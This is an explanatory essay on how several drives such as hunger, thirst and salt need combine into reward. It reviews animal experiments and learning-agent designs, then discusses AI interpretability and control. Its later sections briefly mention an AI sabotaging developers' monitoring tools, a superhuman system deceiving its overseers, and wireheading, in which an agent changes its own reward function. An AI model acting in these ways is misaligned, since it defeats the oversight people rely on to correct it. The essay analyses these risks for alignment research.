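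Separation can also introduce errors. If each module learns its values as though it will control the next action, the agent can wait at the fork forever, and a milder version of this fault can make it choose the wrong path. Mahajan and Seymour give an example with two juices and two steps, in which turning left is worth 3.5 and turning right 4.5. Each module scores a turn as though the agent will then take the second step that is best for that module's juice. When the agent adds up these scores, as Dulberg and colleagues' animal did, both turns score 5, so it turns left half the time. More practice doesn't help, because each module has already learned its own values correctly.

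Dulberg and colleagues recognize that modules need coordination. They suggest that another learner could adjust each module's influence, but that learner would need experience of its own.

### Rats that go one way for food and another for water

Psychologists studied how animals learn to use their own needs as cues long before these models existed. In 1933, Clark Hull showed that rats could learn to respond differently to hunger and thirst. Leeper (1935), in *Motivation and Learning*, reported seven experiments, mostly in mazes, in which rats had to take different routes under different motives. The motives alternated irregularly from day to day, so the rats couldn't succeed by switching routes daily.

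A learner that ignored its needs would do no better than chance in such a maze, but both designs take need into account. Each agent stores only four values for its choices. The combined-state agent has one for each of the two routes in each of two bodily conditions, and the component-value agent has one for each of two outcomes on each route. As in Millidge and colleagues' room, there are too few conditions for the number of states to affect learning speed much.

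The layout of the maze matters more. If food is always at the end of the left route and water at the end of the right, the component-value agent learns the maze quickly. If it goes right by mistake when hungry, it finds water and can use what it learned the next time it is thirsty. The combined-state agent would learn only that turning right is worth little when it is hungry.

Suppose instead that both routes lead to the same box, which holds food on hungry days and water on thirsty days. On hungry days the experimenter opens only the left route, and on thirsty days only the right. The component-value agent learns to expect half a unit of food and half a unit of water in the box. It passes these predictions back to both routes, so it values them equally and can't learn which to take. The combined-state agent has separate entries for hungry and thirsty days, so it can learn the correct turns.

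A rat that mastered the maze with the shared box would therefore be using its bodily condition, or some equivalent memory, as part of the state. If rats have both kinds of learning, they should master the maze with separate boxes in fewer trials, because there they can also rely on knowing where the food and water are.

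## Can an agent act on a new need without retraining?

Leeper's rats had practised in their mazes both hungry and thirsty. A harder test is to give an animal a need it has never had before. If its first shortage of salt changes how it responds to a signal for salt before it has tasted salt again, it can't have learned the new value by trial and error. Psychologists call it revaluation when an animal's needs change the value of an outcome it already knows.

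### Rats that had never been short of salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, ran this test on 12 female rats. Each rat had a thin tube leading into its mouth. A metal lever would come out of one wall with a distinctive sound, and the tube then delivered a squirt of salt solution about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever, on the opposite wall and with a different sound, came before a squirt of sugar solution, and nothing followed the third lever. The squirts arrived whatever the rat did, so this was Pavlovian learning rather than instrumental learning, in which the animal's own action produces the outcome.

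After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. One night the researchers injected them with a diuretic and a hormone that together imitate the body's signals of severe salt shortage. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so this was presumably the first time the rats had felt this need.

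The next day the levers came out without any squirts. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it within seconds and grasped, sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, and all of them stayed within 8 centimeters of it. Even with so few rats, the changes on that first appearance were statistically significant (p = 0.038 for approach and 0.008 for grasping, sniffing and nibbling). The rats' interest in the sugar lever did not change and they still ignored the third lever, so the injection had not simply made them more excitable.

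The researchers gave the rats salt again only after this. The rats now licked their lips and paws at the taste, and these signs of pleasure were 40 times as common as on any earlier day. That night they drank 20.7 ml of a weaker salt solution, compared with 2.7 ml normally. Five days later, with their salt balance restored, they partly went back to avoiding the lever, although they had not tasted the strong solution since the test. This second change is less conclusive than the first because they had been drinking the weaker solution in their home cages while the need passed.

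The researchers also measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after they have been active, in the brains of 21 other rats. In rats that saw the salt lever while short of salt, Fos levels were more than 450% higher than normal in the ventral tegmental area, where many dopamine neurons are. Salt shortage alone produced smaller increases in fewer regions.

The experiment is small, but its results agree with older ones. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers found that rats newly short of salt returned to places where they had previously found it, and drank more of an almond or banana solution that had once been paired with it. Robinson and Berridge also showed a reversal from strong disgust to strong attraction.

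### What each design has stored

Suppose each squirt delivers one unit of salt, one step after the lever appears, and γ is 0.9. The drive weight for salt is −1 in a rat with normal salt balance and +1 in a rat that is short of salt. The table shows what three agents would learn about the salt lever from long training in normal balance, and how they would value it the first time they saw it while short of salt.

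| Agent | Stored for the salt lever | Value in balance | Value when first short of salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD learner that ignores its needs | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Combined-state agent with a table | −0.9 for "lever, in balance"; nothing for "lever, short of salt" | −0.9 | 0 |
| Component-value agent | 0.9 units of salt | −0.9 | 0.9 |

The TD learner stores one number for the lever. That number doesn't depend on the need for salt, so it stays at −0.9 after the injection.

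The combined-state agent has a separate entry for the salt lever in each bodily condition. During training it was always in balance, so it updated only one of those entries. After the injection it looks up the other, which still contains its starting value of 0. The designer set that value, and the agent didn't learn it from experience. If the designer had started every entry at 1, the agent would approach the salt lever, but it would approach the third lever just as eagerly. Seeing the salt lever again doesn't help, because no salt arrives during the test for the agent to learn from.

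The component-value agent has stored an amount of salt for the lever, 0.9, which is correct in any bodily condition. When its body is in balance, it multiplies this amount by −1, gets −0.9, and avoids the lever. After the injection, it multiplies the same amount by 1, gets 0.9, and approaches the lever, without any change to what it has learned.

Millidge and colleagues simulated the experiment in this way, with one external state for each of the two levers, and assumed that approach is proportional to value. Their component-value agent reproduced the rats' behavior before and after the injection. A TD learner that ignored its needs reproduced only the behavior before it. They did not simulate a combined-state agent, but the table shows that it would have failed too. It would have become indifferent to the lever it had avoided before the injection, whereas the TD learner kept avoiding that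 lever.

One difference between the rats and the component-value agent is that the rats' attraction to the lever did not fade over ten appearances without salt, and in some cases it grew. The agent should lower its salt prediction after each of these appearances. With a learning rate of 0.1, the prediction would fall from 0.9 to about 0.31 after ten. A much lower learning rate would remove most of this mismatch, but it wouldn't explain any growth.

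### What the agent must have from birth

Millidge and colleagues explicitly assume that the animal can sense how much salt it receives and that it has a "hardwired" component that predicts salt. Both have to be in place before the animal needs salt. An agent with components only for food, water and unpleasant tastes would have stored the squirt as an unpleasant taste and avoided the lever after the injection.

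The agent also needs a built-in rule that turns the state of the body into a drive weight. The rats had never been short of salt, so they could not have learned from experience that its weight becomes positive in a shortage. A built-in rule is plausible for salt, since a severe shortage can kill. But a component-value agent can act on a new need only if it already has a component for what it lacks. If its body ran short of a mineral for which it had no component, it would be no better off than the combined-state agent.

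The simplest rule for the weight, used in the fork world, is the set point minus the current level, which is zero for an animal in balance. Under that rule, salt should have been neutral to the rats before the injection, but they found it disgusting. Drive reduction fits better because it accounts for the size of the dose. If the drive D is half the squared distance from the set point, a dose of 2 units raises D from 0 to 2 in a rat in balance, for a reward of −2. In a rat 5 units short, the same dose lowers D from 12.5 to 4.5, for a reward of 8. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* takes this approach, adding a drive function to a standard reinforcement learner to model how the taste of salt and the need for it act together.

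Recordings made while rats tasted salt give good support for the change of sign itself. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that the activity of dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area fell below normal when rats in sodium balance tasted a salty solution. After salt depletion, the same taste produced peaks in activity even larger than those for sugar.

### A model of the world

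A model-based agent could also pass the salt test. It would remember that salt follows the lever, work out what salt is worth to a body that is short of it, and approach the lever. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, favor this kind of explanation, but they say that a model that learns its values from experience would have no value for pleasant saltiness, because every strong taste of salt the rats remembered was unpleasant. Robinson and Berridge suggest that the rats used a memory of the taste itself and worked out its value afresh.

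Under this explanation, the agent still maximizes a scalar reward, R. But it now has to know enough about R to calculate it for a condition it has never been in, whereas in the construction it only had to receive the number, and that knowledge could stay outside the agent.

The same is true of the combined-state agent that relabels its experience. If it records each squirt as one unit of salt and has the rule that sets the weights, it can fill in the entry for "lever, short of salt" during training, long before it runs short. The experiment is therefore evidence against a table-based learner that uses only the rewards it has received, but not against a single reward.

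Millidge and colleagues prefer their own account partly because planning takes a lot of computation and probably depends on the cortex, while fruit flies, which have no cortex, also adjust their behavior to their needs. This is a fair reason to look for a simpler account in general, but a weaker one in the salt experiment, where the model has to cover only one step, from the lever to the salt.

A component-value agent can predict how much salt will follow the lever, but only a model-based agent knows which event comes next. Suppose rats learn that a light follows the lever and salt follows the light. The experimenter then shows the light many times without the lever or salt, and afterwards makes the rats short of salt for the first time. A model-based rat would ignore the lever, because it knows that the lever leads to the light and that the light no longer leads to salt. A component-value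 rat would still approach the lever, because it would have corrected its salt prediction only for the light.

### A network that generalizes

Unlike a table, a neural network would produce some value for the new condition, but that value could easily be wrong. If the network was trained only in balance, its training data contain no evidence that the value of salt depends on need, and the simplest extrapolation is that the lever is still worth −0.9.

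The network would do better if the rats had a little relevant experience. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Steven Byrnes raises the possibility that laboratory rats may sometimes have been slightly short of salt and that some of their food may have tasted slightly salty. Suppose a salty taste was worth −0.9 to a rat in balance and −0.7 to a rat with a tenth of a severe shortage. Extending a straight line through these two points gives +1.1 for a severe shortage.

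Byrnes doesn't think this is the most likely explanation, but he considers it worth checking. The network would have to extend what it learned far beyond its experience, from faintly salty food to a solution three times as salty as seawater, and from mild shortages to a severe one. An experimenter could test this explanation by raising rats on a diet with a constant, generous supply of salt and no variation in taste. If these rats approached the lever as readily as others, generalization from earlier shortages would be an unlikely explanation.

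### A gain on the stored value

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, propose that the state of the brain changes the effect of a stored value at the moment the animal meets the cue. They represent that state by a factor κ (kappa), which is 1 if nothing has changed since training. Multiplying the stored value by κ could not explain the salt result, since a large κ would make −0.9 even more negative. In the version that Robinson and Berridge apply to their rats, the brain instead adds the logarithm of κ to the learned value:

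value now = learned value + log κ

When κ is 1, log κ is 0 and the lever is worth −0.9, as before. When κ is 10, log κ is about 2.3 and the lever is worth 1.4. The lever's value becomes positive when κ exceeds about 2.5.

κ can apply only to cues for salt. If salt shortage added 2.3 to every cue, the third lever, which had predicted nothing, would go from 0 to 2.3 and become more attractive than the salt lever, but the rats ignored it. The animal must therefore have stored what each lever predicted as well as how good or bad it was. This fits Robinson and Berridge's view that the rats used a memory of the taste, but it also makes the theory more like the component-value agent, since both now need a record of salt and a signal of how much the body needs it.

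The two theories still make different predictions. Suppose the experimenter gives some rats extra salt before each training session, so that they dislike the squirt more and learn a value of −1.8 instead of −0.9. With κ at 10, the gain theory predicts that these rats will later value the lever at 0.5 and the others at 1.4. The component-value agent learns to expect the same 0.9 units of salt in both cases, so the component-value theory predicts that both groups will be equally attracted to the lever.

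### Dopamine on the first trial after a meal

A rat may be used to being full but never have encountered a particular lever while full. In *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016) trained hungry rats to press one lever for food pellets and another for sugar solution. Before each of two test sessions, the rats had free access to either the pellets or the solution for an hour. On average, the eight rats in the reported results ate 11.5 g of pellets or drank about 25 ml of solution, and afterwards they preferred the other reward.

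On some trials only one lever was available. A cue showed which lever it would be, the lever came out five seconds later, and the reward arrived two seconds after the rat pressed it. The researchers measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. On the first such trial for each lever, dopamine was lower between the lever's appearance and the reward if the rat had just had its fill of that lever's reward (p = 0.012). The rat had not yet received that reward in the session, so it couldn't have learned the difference from new experience with the lever.

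Millidge and colleagues treat this as important evidence for their model, which reproduces it after they fit the drive weights to the data. But their model also predicts a difference at the cue, because the rat already knows from the cue which reward is coming. Papageorgiou and colleagues looked for this difference on the first trial and did not find it. Dopamine at the cue was lower than in the previous session for both rewards. They compared the later period after noticing a gap in their graph, so that result is less secure than one from a planned test.

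Within the first fifth of the session, the response to the cues also began to depend on which reward the rat had already had. Papageorgiou and colleagues conclude that rats mostly need to experience a reward in their new condition before dopamine fully adjusts. When the rats were hungry again in a later session, the response to the cues was back to normal from the first trial. A component-value agent would show the same recovery by restoring its old weights, and a combined-state agent would show it because its entries for the hungry condition had not changed while it was full.

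A later study, *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (Robke, Arbab and colleagues, 2024), found faster changes at the cue itself. The researchers trained rats to expect food after a cue, then let them eat until they were full. Dopamine release at the cue fell rapidly, without any new pairings of the cue with food. It fell whether the rats had lost interest in one food or were full in general. This supports immediate revaluation, although a general drop in motivation can explain the effect of general fullness without any prediction of a specific food.

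### Learning about things one doesn't need

The salt rats learned where salt came from when they did not need it. Other animals seem to learn little in that situation. Examples are Cone and colleagues' rats, which were trained while in sodium balance, and the fish that first encountered a stimulus when full.

The basic component-value agent can't explain this because it learns equally well in every condition. The result does follow if the learning rate is multiplied by the square of the weight. With a base learning rate of 0.1 and a weight of 0.1, the effective rate is 0.001, so after 50 pairings the agent has learned only about 5% of the correct amount. When the need arises, the agent multiplies a large weight by a prediction close to zero and behaves as if it had learned nothing.

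The same rule allows the salt rats to learn, because the square of −1 is 1. An animal would learn quickly about things it needs or can't stand, and slowly about things it is indifferent to. This seems a sensible way to use limited memory, but an animal can be unprepared for a need just because it was comfortable during training.

The two sets of results are still hard to reconcile. Van Swieten and Bogacz assigned salt a small positive weight in rats close to salt balance to explain Cone and colleagues' data. Robinson and Berridge's rats, when in balance, behaved as if the weight were strongly negative. Differences in the strength or delivery of the salt might explain this, but a weight that depends only on the body can't reflect them.

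### Rats that had to taste the drink again

The most direct evidence against immediate revaluation comes from instrumental learning. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar solution and pull a chain for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected the lever and chain. Byrnes recounts that the thirsty rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain.

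Other rats first had sessions in which sugar solution and pellets arrived from time to time, with no lever or chain. Rats that had these sessions while thirsty later pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain when thirsty, but rats that had them while hungry did not. Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning. The rat has to drink sugar solution when thirsty to learn that the solution is especially good in that condition.

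Neither design fully explains this result. A component-value agent that predicts water should have switched to the lever at once, even without the extra sessions. The combined-state agent correctly predicts that rats without the extra sessions will fail, because they have never pressed the lever while thirsty. But the rats with the extra sessions succeeded, and they had never pressed it while thirsty either. The combined-state agent's table cannot connect the drink they had when thirsty with the lever they pressed when hungry.

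A model-based agent that learns R from experience fits these results best. It learns in training that the lever brings sugar solution, and in the earlier sessions that sugar solution is good when it is thirsty. Without those sessions, it has no value for sugar solution when thirsty. Such an agent would fail the salt test, however, so an animal that passes that test but also needs the sugar solution sessions must have some of R built in and learn the rest.

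It can be hard to judge what counts as new experience. Shipley and Colwill used a more dilute sugar solution and found that thirsty rats switched to the lever immediately. Dickinson and Balleine got the same result when they used a more dilute solution, and they suggest that it tasted like water, which the rats had often drunk when thirsty.

### Close to the outcome and far from it

Dayan and Berridge think Pavlovian and instrumental learning may differ here. A cue can take on a new value as soon as the need changes, but an animal may have to taste the outcome again before it changes the actions that produce that outcome. Byrnes doubts that this distinction matters much to the rat and points instead to the distance between the action and the outcome.

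His best evidence comes from an incidental detail of the original experiments. After pressing the lever, the rats had to walk to a food tray and push open a flap. In Balleine's 1992 study, rats trained while hungry still pressed the lever often when full, but they did not go into the tray. Rats trained while not hungry pressed the lever slowly when hungry, but often went into the tray. Both actions were instrumental, but only the one closer to the food changed immediately with need.

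Byrnes suggests that the brain predicts specific events in the body, such as the taste of salt, and that innate circuits respond to these predictions according to need. These predictions begin only shortly before the outcome. A separate prediction of general value begins much earlier, but the brain has to learn how need affects that value.

We can put rough numbers on this proposal, although Byrnes warns that the brain's discounting is probably unlike the kind in reinforcement learning. Suppose a rat learned when hungry that a pellet is worth 1. The discount factor is 0.9 for its general value and 0.5 for its food prediction. The flap is one step from the pellet, and the lever is four steps away from it. The rat is now very full, so it gives the food prediction a weight of −2 and adds the result to the old general value.

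| Action | Old general value | Weighted food prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the flap | 0.9 | −2 × 0.5 = −1.0 | −0.10 |
| Press the lever | 0.66 | −2 × 0.06 = −0.13 | 0.53 |

The rat presses the lever and then leaves the flap shut, as Balleine's rats did.

Dickinson described a similar experience of his own. On holiday in Sicily he ate watermelon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he set off to find more watermelon, and felt no nausea until he was close to the stalls.

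Another salt experiment supports Byrnes's view. Dickinson and Nicholas (1983) gave rats salt water and plain water in the same cage. One group got the salt water by pressing a lever and the plain water without pressing. For the other group it was the reverse. When the rats were later short of salt, both groups pressed the lever, now disconnected, equally often, though they pressed more if they had received more salt in training. Being in a place where they expected salt evidently made the rats more active, but they did not apply the new value of salt to the action that had produced it. A component-value agent with separate predictions for each action would have pressed more in the first group.

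### Habits that outlast a need

In 1946, Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt reported an experiment in which thirsty rats learned a simple maze with water on one side and food on the other. When the researchers then tested them hungry instead of thirsty, the rats kept going to the side with the water.

A component-value agent that had stored the amount of food on the other side would have gone there at once. The version with need-dependent learning matches the rats' behavior a little better. In that version, a rat that is not at all hungry during training gives food a weight of 0 and learns nothing about where it is. At the test, it would expect no food on either side, and its prediction of water would have a weight of 0 because it was no longer thirsty. Both sides would score 0, so it should have chosen each about half the time. The rats kept choosing the water side, which suggests that something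 other than current value was guiding them.

A habit could produce this behavior. Thirst helped build the rats' tendency to turn toward the water, but that tendency doesn't represent the amount of water as a separate quantity that the animal could reweight.

Suppose a rat does learn about both food and water, and also has a habit strength for each turn. Each time the rat makes a turn, the habit strength for that turn moves a tenth of the way toward the reward the rat receives. With a thirst of 2, five trips to the water on the right bring the right turn's habit strength to 0.82, and fifty bring it to 1.99. The rat then becomes hungry and stops being thirsty, so the food on the left now has a value of 1 and the water on the right has a value of 0. When the rat chooses, it adds each turn's habit strength to its current value.

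After five trips, the scores are 1 for left and 0.82 for right, so the rat goes left immediately. After fifty trips, they are 1 and 1.99, so it goes right. It finds water it doesn't want, and the habit weakens to 1.79. The rat makes seven wrong turns before the habit falls below 1 and it goes to the food, even though its values were correct from the first trial.

The example agrees with a 1982 study by Adams, in which long training made rats insensitive to a drop in the value of what their action earned. Papageorgiou and colleagues' rats may have shown the same lag. On the first trial after a large meal, their dopamine differed between the two levers, but the time they took to press each one did not differ significantly (0.42 and 0.60 seconds on average).

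A commenter on *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* objected that the lag affects only model-free learning, because a model-based agent whose reward changed would look ahead, see that its old plans led to nothing it wanted, and change its behavior at once. That holds for an agent that plans every action with an up-to-date reward function. But an agent that relies on habits to save time would still start some of its old actions before working out where they led.

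## What does the reduction to one reward hide?

If we choose the reward function after watching an animal, we can describe anything it does as maximizing reward. Even if it starves beside a full dish, we can say it found starving more rewarding than eating. So before we accept that several drives reduce to one reward, we should ask what behavior would count against the idea.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) points out that if any utility function is allowed, anything can count as an agent, because the function can be a constant. A stone that gets a utility of 5 whatever happens maximizes its utility by lying still. The paper notes that such a model is uninformative, although none of its predictions are false.

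Less extreme cases are harder to spot. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes retells an example about a restaurant customer who pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap back, and so on. She is wasting her money if she cares which pizza she eats, but she is getting what she paid for if she enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen. Byrnes cites Rohin Shah's observation that an agent with preferences over whole histories can behave in any way and still be acting optimally.

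Economists have had a similar argument about self-interest. *Reward is not enough* (2022), a critique of Silver and colleagues, cites Amartya Sen's objection to defining rational behavior as self-interest in each act. If whatever a person chooses counts as her interest, she can never act against her own interest.

### Fixing the reward function in advance

The reduction is more informative if we restrict the reward function before we look at the behavior. With hunger and thirst measured in steps of 0.1, the animal at the fork has 121 possible bodily conditions and must turn left or right in each. That gives 2¹²¹ possible rules for turning, or about 2.7 × 10³⁶. If R can be any function of the combined state and the action, each of these rules is optimal for some R, including a rule to eat only when full.

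The need-weighted sum allows far fewer rules. Suppose the animal turns left when k × hunger is greater than thirst, where the number k sets how much hunger counts relative to thirst. Leaving ties aside, changing k can produce only 64 different rules. An animal that went left with a hunger of 0.3 and a thirst of 0.2, but right with a hunger of 0.6 and the same thirst, would refute this account for every k.

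Researchers can compare rival reward functions by how accurately they describe behavior. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* modeled people as learners who seek money and also receive an internal reward for finding states that are novel, surprising or informative, depending on the model. The novelty-seeking model described their behavior most accurately. This result is informative because each model had a fixed definition of reward beforehand, and the one based on surprise or information could have fit better. The novelty-seeking model also used two parallel systems to learn from internal and external rewards, then combined their values in a weighted sum, so accounts with several drives can be tested in the same way.

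A reward function may predict behavior yet explain little about what produces it. Vamplew and colleagues point out that describing everything a squirrel does as maximizing a reward for "survival" doesn't help anyone understand how that reward works or build a machine that behaves like a squirrel. A commenter on *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* observed that one could replace "reward" with "physics" throughout *Reward is Enough* and keep all the supporting arguments. Physics does explain intelligence in some sense, but that is no reason to stop studying brains.

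The construction for hunger and thirst has the same limitation, because it produces a Markov decision process, which models the animal's problem. Abel and colleagues complain that reinforcement learning has standard models of environments but no standard model of an agent. A theorist could write down the correct R for the rats that ran short of salt without knowing whether they planned, looked up a value or reweighted a prediction.

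There can also be a gap between the reward that trains an agent and what the agent then pursues. *Math for AI safety* (2026) warns against assuming that an agent trained by reinforcement learning will adopt the training reward as its own goal once it is in use. Byrnes's counterexample is that many people avoid addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicted, although taking them would be rewarding. Their learned values conflict with their reward function, and they act on the learned values.

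### Is juice food or drink?

Suppose an experimenter trains an animal using only juice, which contains both sugar and water. During training, the animal's hunger and thirst always rise and fall together, and its reward for a cup of juice equals their shared level. When both are 0.8, the reward is 0.8. Many motives would produce these same rewards. The table shows five, and what each implies once the animal is only hungry or only thirsty.

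| What the animal values juice as | Reward in training (hunger 0.8, thirst 0.8) | Hunger 0.9, thirst 0.1 | Hunger 0.1, thirst 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Drink | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Half food, half drink | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Relief of the greater need | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Something good only if it needs both | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If each animal could rest instead, for a reward of 0.3, the first would ignore the juice when thirsty and the second would ignore it when hungry. The third and fourth would drink it in both conditions, and the fifth in neither. We could not have identified which animal we had from its past rewards, however long the record.

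The component-value agent avoids the ambiguity if it has sensors for sugar and water. It then stores the juice as (0.5, 0.5) and values it at 0.5 in both new conditions. The extra information comes from the sensors, and a learner that receives only the total never gets it.

But the scalar reward is only part of the problem, because the experimenter also kept hunger and thirst equal. If we know that the reward is a weighted sum of the two, one more session with a hunger of 0.9 and a thirst of 0.1 is enough to find the weights. A reward of 0.5 in that session would mean that the weights are 0.5 each. A combined-state agent could therefore learn everything that matters for its choices about juice if hunger and thirst varied independently during training. And anyone who has the formula for R can read the sugar and water terms from it. The information is lost only when the learner, or the person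 studying it, gets nothing but the total.

People can be in the animal's position about their own motives. In *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, Byrnes imagines someone who has always thought of himself as a football fan and never noticed that he watches football only to fit in with his friends. He values a match as much as a true fan does, and only a change in his friendships would reveal the difference.

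### Reading and removing a motive

Byrnes wants to make such motives visible in artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the range of human abilities. Suppose developers notice an AI thinking about its own thought processes. It might be improving them in a way the developers would welcome, or planning to sabotage their monitoring tools. The AI's value function rates the thought highly in both cases. If the AI predicted each component of its reward separately, the developers could see which component made the thought attractive. They could tell, for example, whether the AI expected to fulfill yesterday's command or last week's.

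This would help with the football fan, whose match would score high on approval and low on sport. It would help less with Byrnes's own example of sabotage. An AI might want to disable the monitoring tools because they slow its work on yesterday's command. That plan would score high on "yesterday's command", and so would an honest plan to do the same work, because component values show which reward the agent expects but not how it expects to get it.

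Byrnes also wants developers to be able to steer an AI as a driver steers a car, whose wheels must respond as soon as the steering wheel turns. When developers change a scalar reward, basic TD learning carries the correction back by only one step per trial. A state nine steps before the reward keeps its old value until the tenth trial. Byrnes thinks retraining an early AGI from scratch could take a year or more. With separate components, developers could set one weight to zero and change every evaluation at once, although old habits would take longer to fade.

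Another way to combine the components, which Byrnes suggests, is to take their minimum, so that the AI acts only if every component favors the action. A plan with component values of 5, 5 and −1 would then rank below a plan with values of 1, 1 and 1, even though its sum is higher (9 versus 3).

Deleting a component removes its motive, but the agent may need new experience to act well on the motives that are left. As in the two-room example, component values depend on how the agent behaved while learning them. If the agent always chose company over a meal in one room, its food component predicts no food there, so without the company component it may walk past that room even when hungry. Byrnes's expectation that the AI will evaluate everything as if the deleted component had never existed is therefore too strong.

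### Explanations and trade-offs that people can review

Vamplew and colleagues are more concerned with what happens after deployment. If a system with a single reward does something undesirable, it can report what state it perceived and that its action had the highest expected reward, which doesn't help its users much. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley describe a better report, in which an agent explains that it went left because the detour added a few seconds but halved the risk of hitting someone.

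Vamplew and colleagues also want people to be able to change the trade-off. A self-driving car has to balance travel time, energy use and harm to people, animals and property. Its engineers are probably not ethicists or lawyers, and may not bear responsibility for its use. Vamplew and colleagues propose that the system first learn a set of policies covering all the trade-offs its overseers might want. An overseer then selects one policy, the system carries it out, and the overseer reviews the result. If the trade-off was wrong, the overseer can choose another policy without retraining the system. If the system's predictions were wrong, it needs more training. If an objective nobody had thought of turns out to matter, the developers have to change the system itself.

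A system may also have to make a trade-off that its training didn't cover. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of a parrot loose in an automated factory. The system recognizes an animal but has never had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety, damage to products and lost production. An agent with separate objectives could detect that it is uncertain about the trade-off and refer the decision to a person, or shut down safely if nobody is available. If the parrot flies straight into the production line, the system has to act at once and report its decision for review.

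These are good reasons to predict outcomes separately, but they don't require the reward itself to be a list. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed to OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. Its developers added prediction outputs mainly to diagnose what it was doing. In principle, an agent that maximizes one reward could also predict delay and collision risk, and give the same explanation about the detour. Such an agent would be harder to switch immediately to a new trade-off, since its policy would still reflect the old one.

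Vamplew and colleagues concede that learning many policies takes more computation than learning one. They also concede that oversight may fail with a superhuman system, because it might deceive its overseers or its reasoning might be too complex for them to follow. The researchers still think separate objectives would make such a system more transparent than a single objective would.

### Separate rewards can still be wrong or ignored

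A single drive can be defined wrongly, just as a scalar reward can. An animal that measures food by sweetness will count saccharin as food. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) studies simulated agents whose bodily needs are linked, so that one has a reason to feed the other. An agent can estimate its partner's need from the partner's emotional expressions, using a decoder trained on its own body. If the partner expressed hunger differently, the agent's drive to help would respond to a need the partner didn't have. Keeping that drive separate from the others would make the error easier to find but wouldn't prevent it.

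Someone also has to set the weights. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) gives the example of turning Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics into an objective with three terms, the usual way to handle several goals. If a unit of harm to a person had a weight of 100 and each obeyed order a weight of 10, eleven orders would outweigh one unit of harm. Vamplew and colleagues offer a partial solution, letting people compare what the policies do instead of asking them for numbers in advance. But people can still overlook consequences when they compare policies, especially with many objectives.

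Recent tests show that a language model can receive separate rewards and still fail to balance them. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini simple 100-step management tasks, with ten trials per model on each task. In one task, the model had to keep two quantities close to their targets while both drifted at random. At each step it received each quantity's level and a separate score for each kind of success or failure. The model gained 1 point for each unit it consumed. When a level was more than 10 units from its target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of the difference.

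Both models mostly succeeded when they had only one quantity to control. With two, they often did well for a while and then pushed one quantity far past its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini controlled both for about 40 steps but finished with the second quantity 227 units too high. In another, it kept increasing the amount it added and ended almost 11,000 units above the target. Near the end, it was earning 325 points per step for consumption and losing about 110,000.

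In another task, the model split as many as 10 units per step between two goals with diminishing returns, and it lost points if their totals became unequal. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all 10 units to the first goal from the 11th step onward. By the last step, it was gaining less than 1 point from that goal and losing 460 for the imbalance. A hint about balance in the instructions improved performance but did not stop the failures.

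These results are weak evidence about the component-value agent. Both models were small and from 2024, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose report selected trials instead of overall failure rates. The models also read their rewards as text and did not learn component values from them. The experiment does show that displaying separate rewards is not enough, since the agent also has to combine them sensibly.

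Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several causes, including that the models tend to repeat their own recent actions and that training may have added different rewards linearly, which favors extremes. If a unit given to the first goal is worth 1.01 and a unit given to the second is worth 1, a linear sum is highest when everything goes to the first. They propose training with rewards that flatten out or turn negative as a quantity grows. This might well help, but such rewards can still be added into one number, so the protection would come from their shape rather than from keeping them separate.

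*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) applies the same ideas to agents that move around a grid. In one environment with food, drink and gold, the agent receives separate scores for eating and drinking, for too little and too much of each, and for gold, of which it can never have too much. Separate scores are useful to whoever evaluates the agent. An agent that collects 40 units of gold and stays healthy has the same total as one that collects 90 and loses 50 points to thirst, but an evaluator would not want to treat the two as equally safe. The essay *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* argues for goals with a target range, but describes this as one of several necessary properties, not a sufficient one.

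### An agent that can change its own weights

So far, the agent has been able to change its drive weights only by eating and drinking. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Holtman calls a reward function "Platonic" if it lies outside the agent's universe, where nothing can corrupt it. The agent then has no reason to protect it. In a real machine, though, the weights are numbers in memory, and an agent that plans well enough might find actions that alter them.

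*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), by Everitt and colleagues, explains that if an agent's future reward depends on whatever reward function it has by then, it can gain by changing the function instead of the world. Researchers call this wireheading. The paper describes a remedy in which the agent simulates the results of its plans and judges them all by its current reward function.

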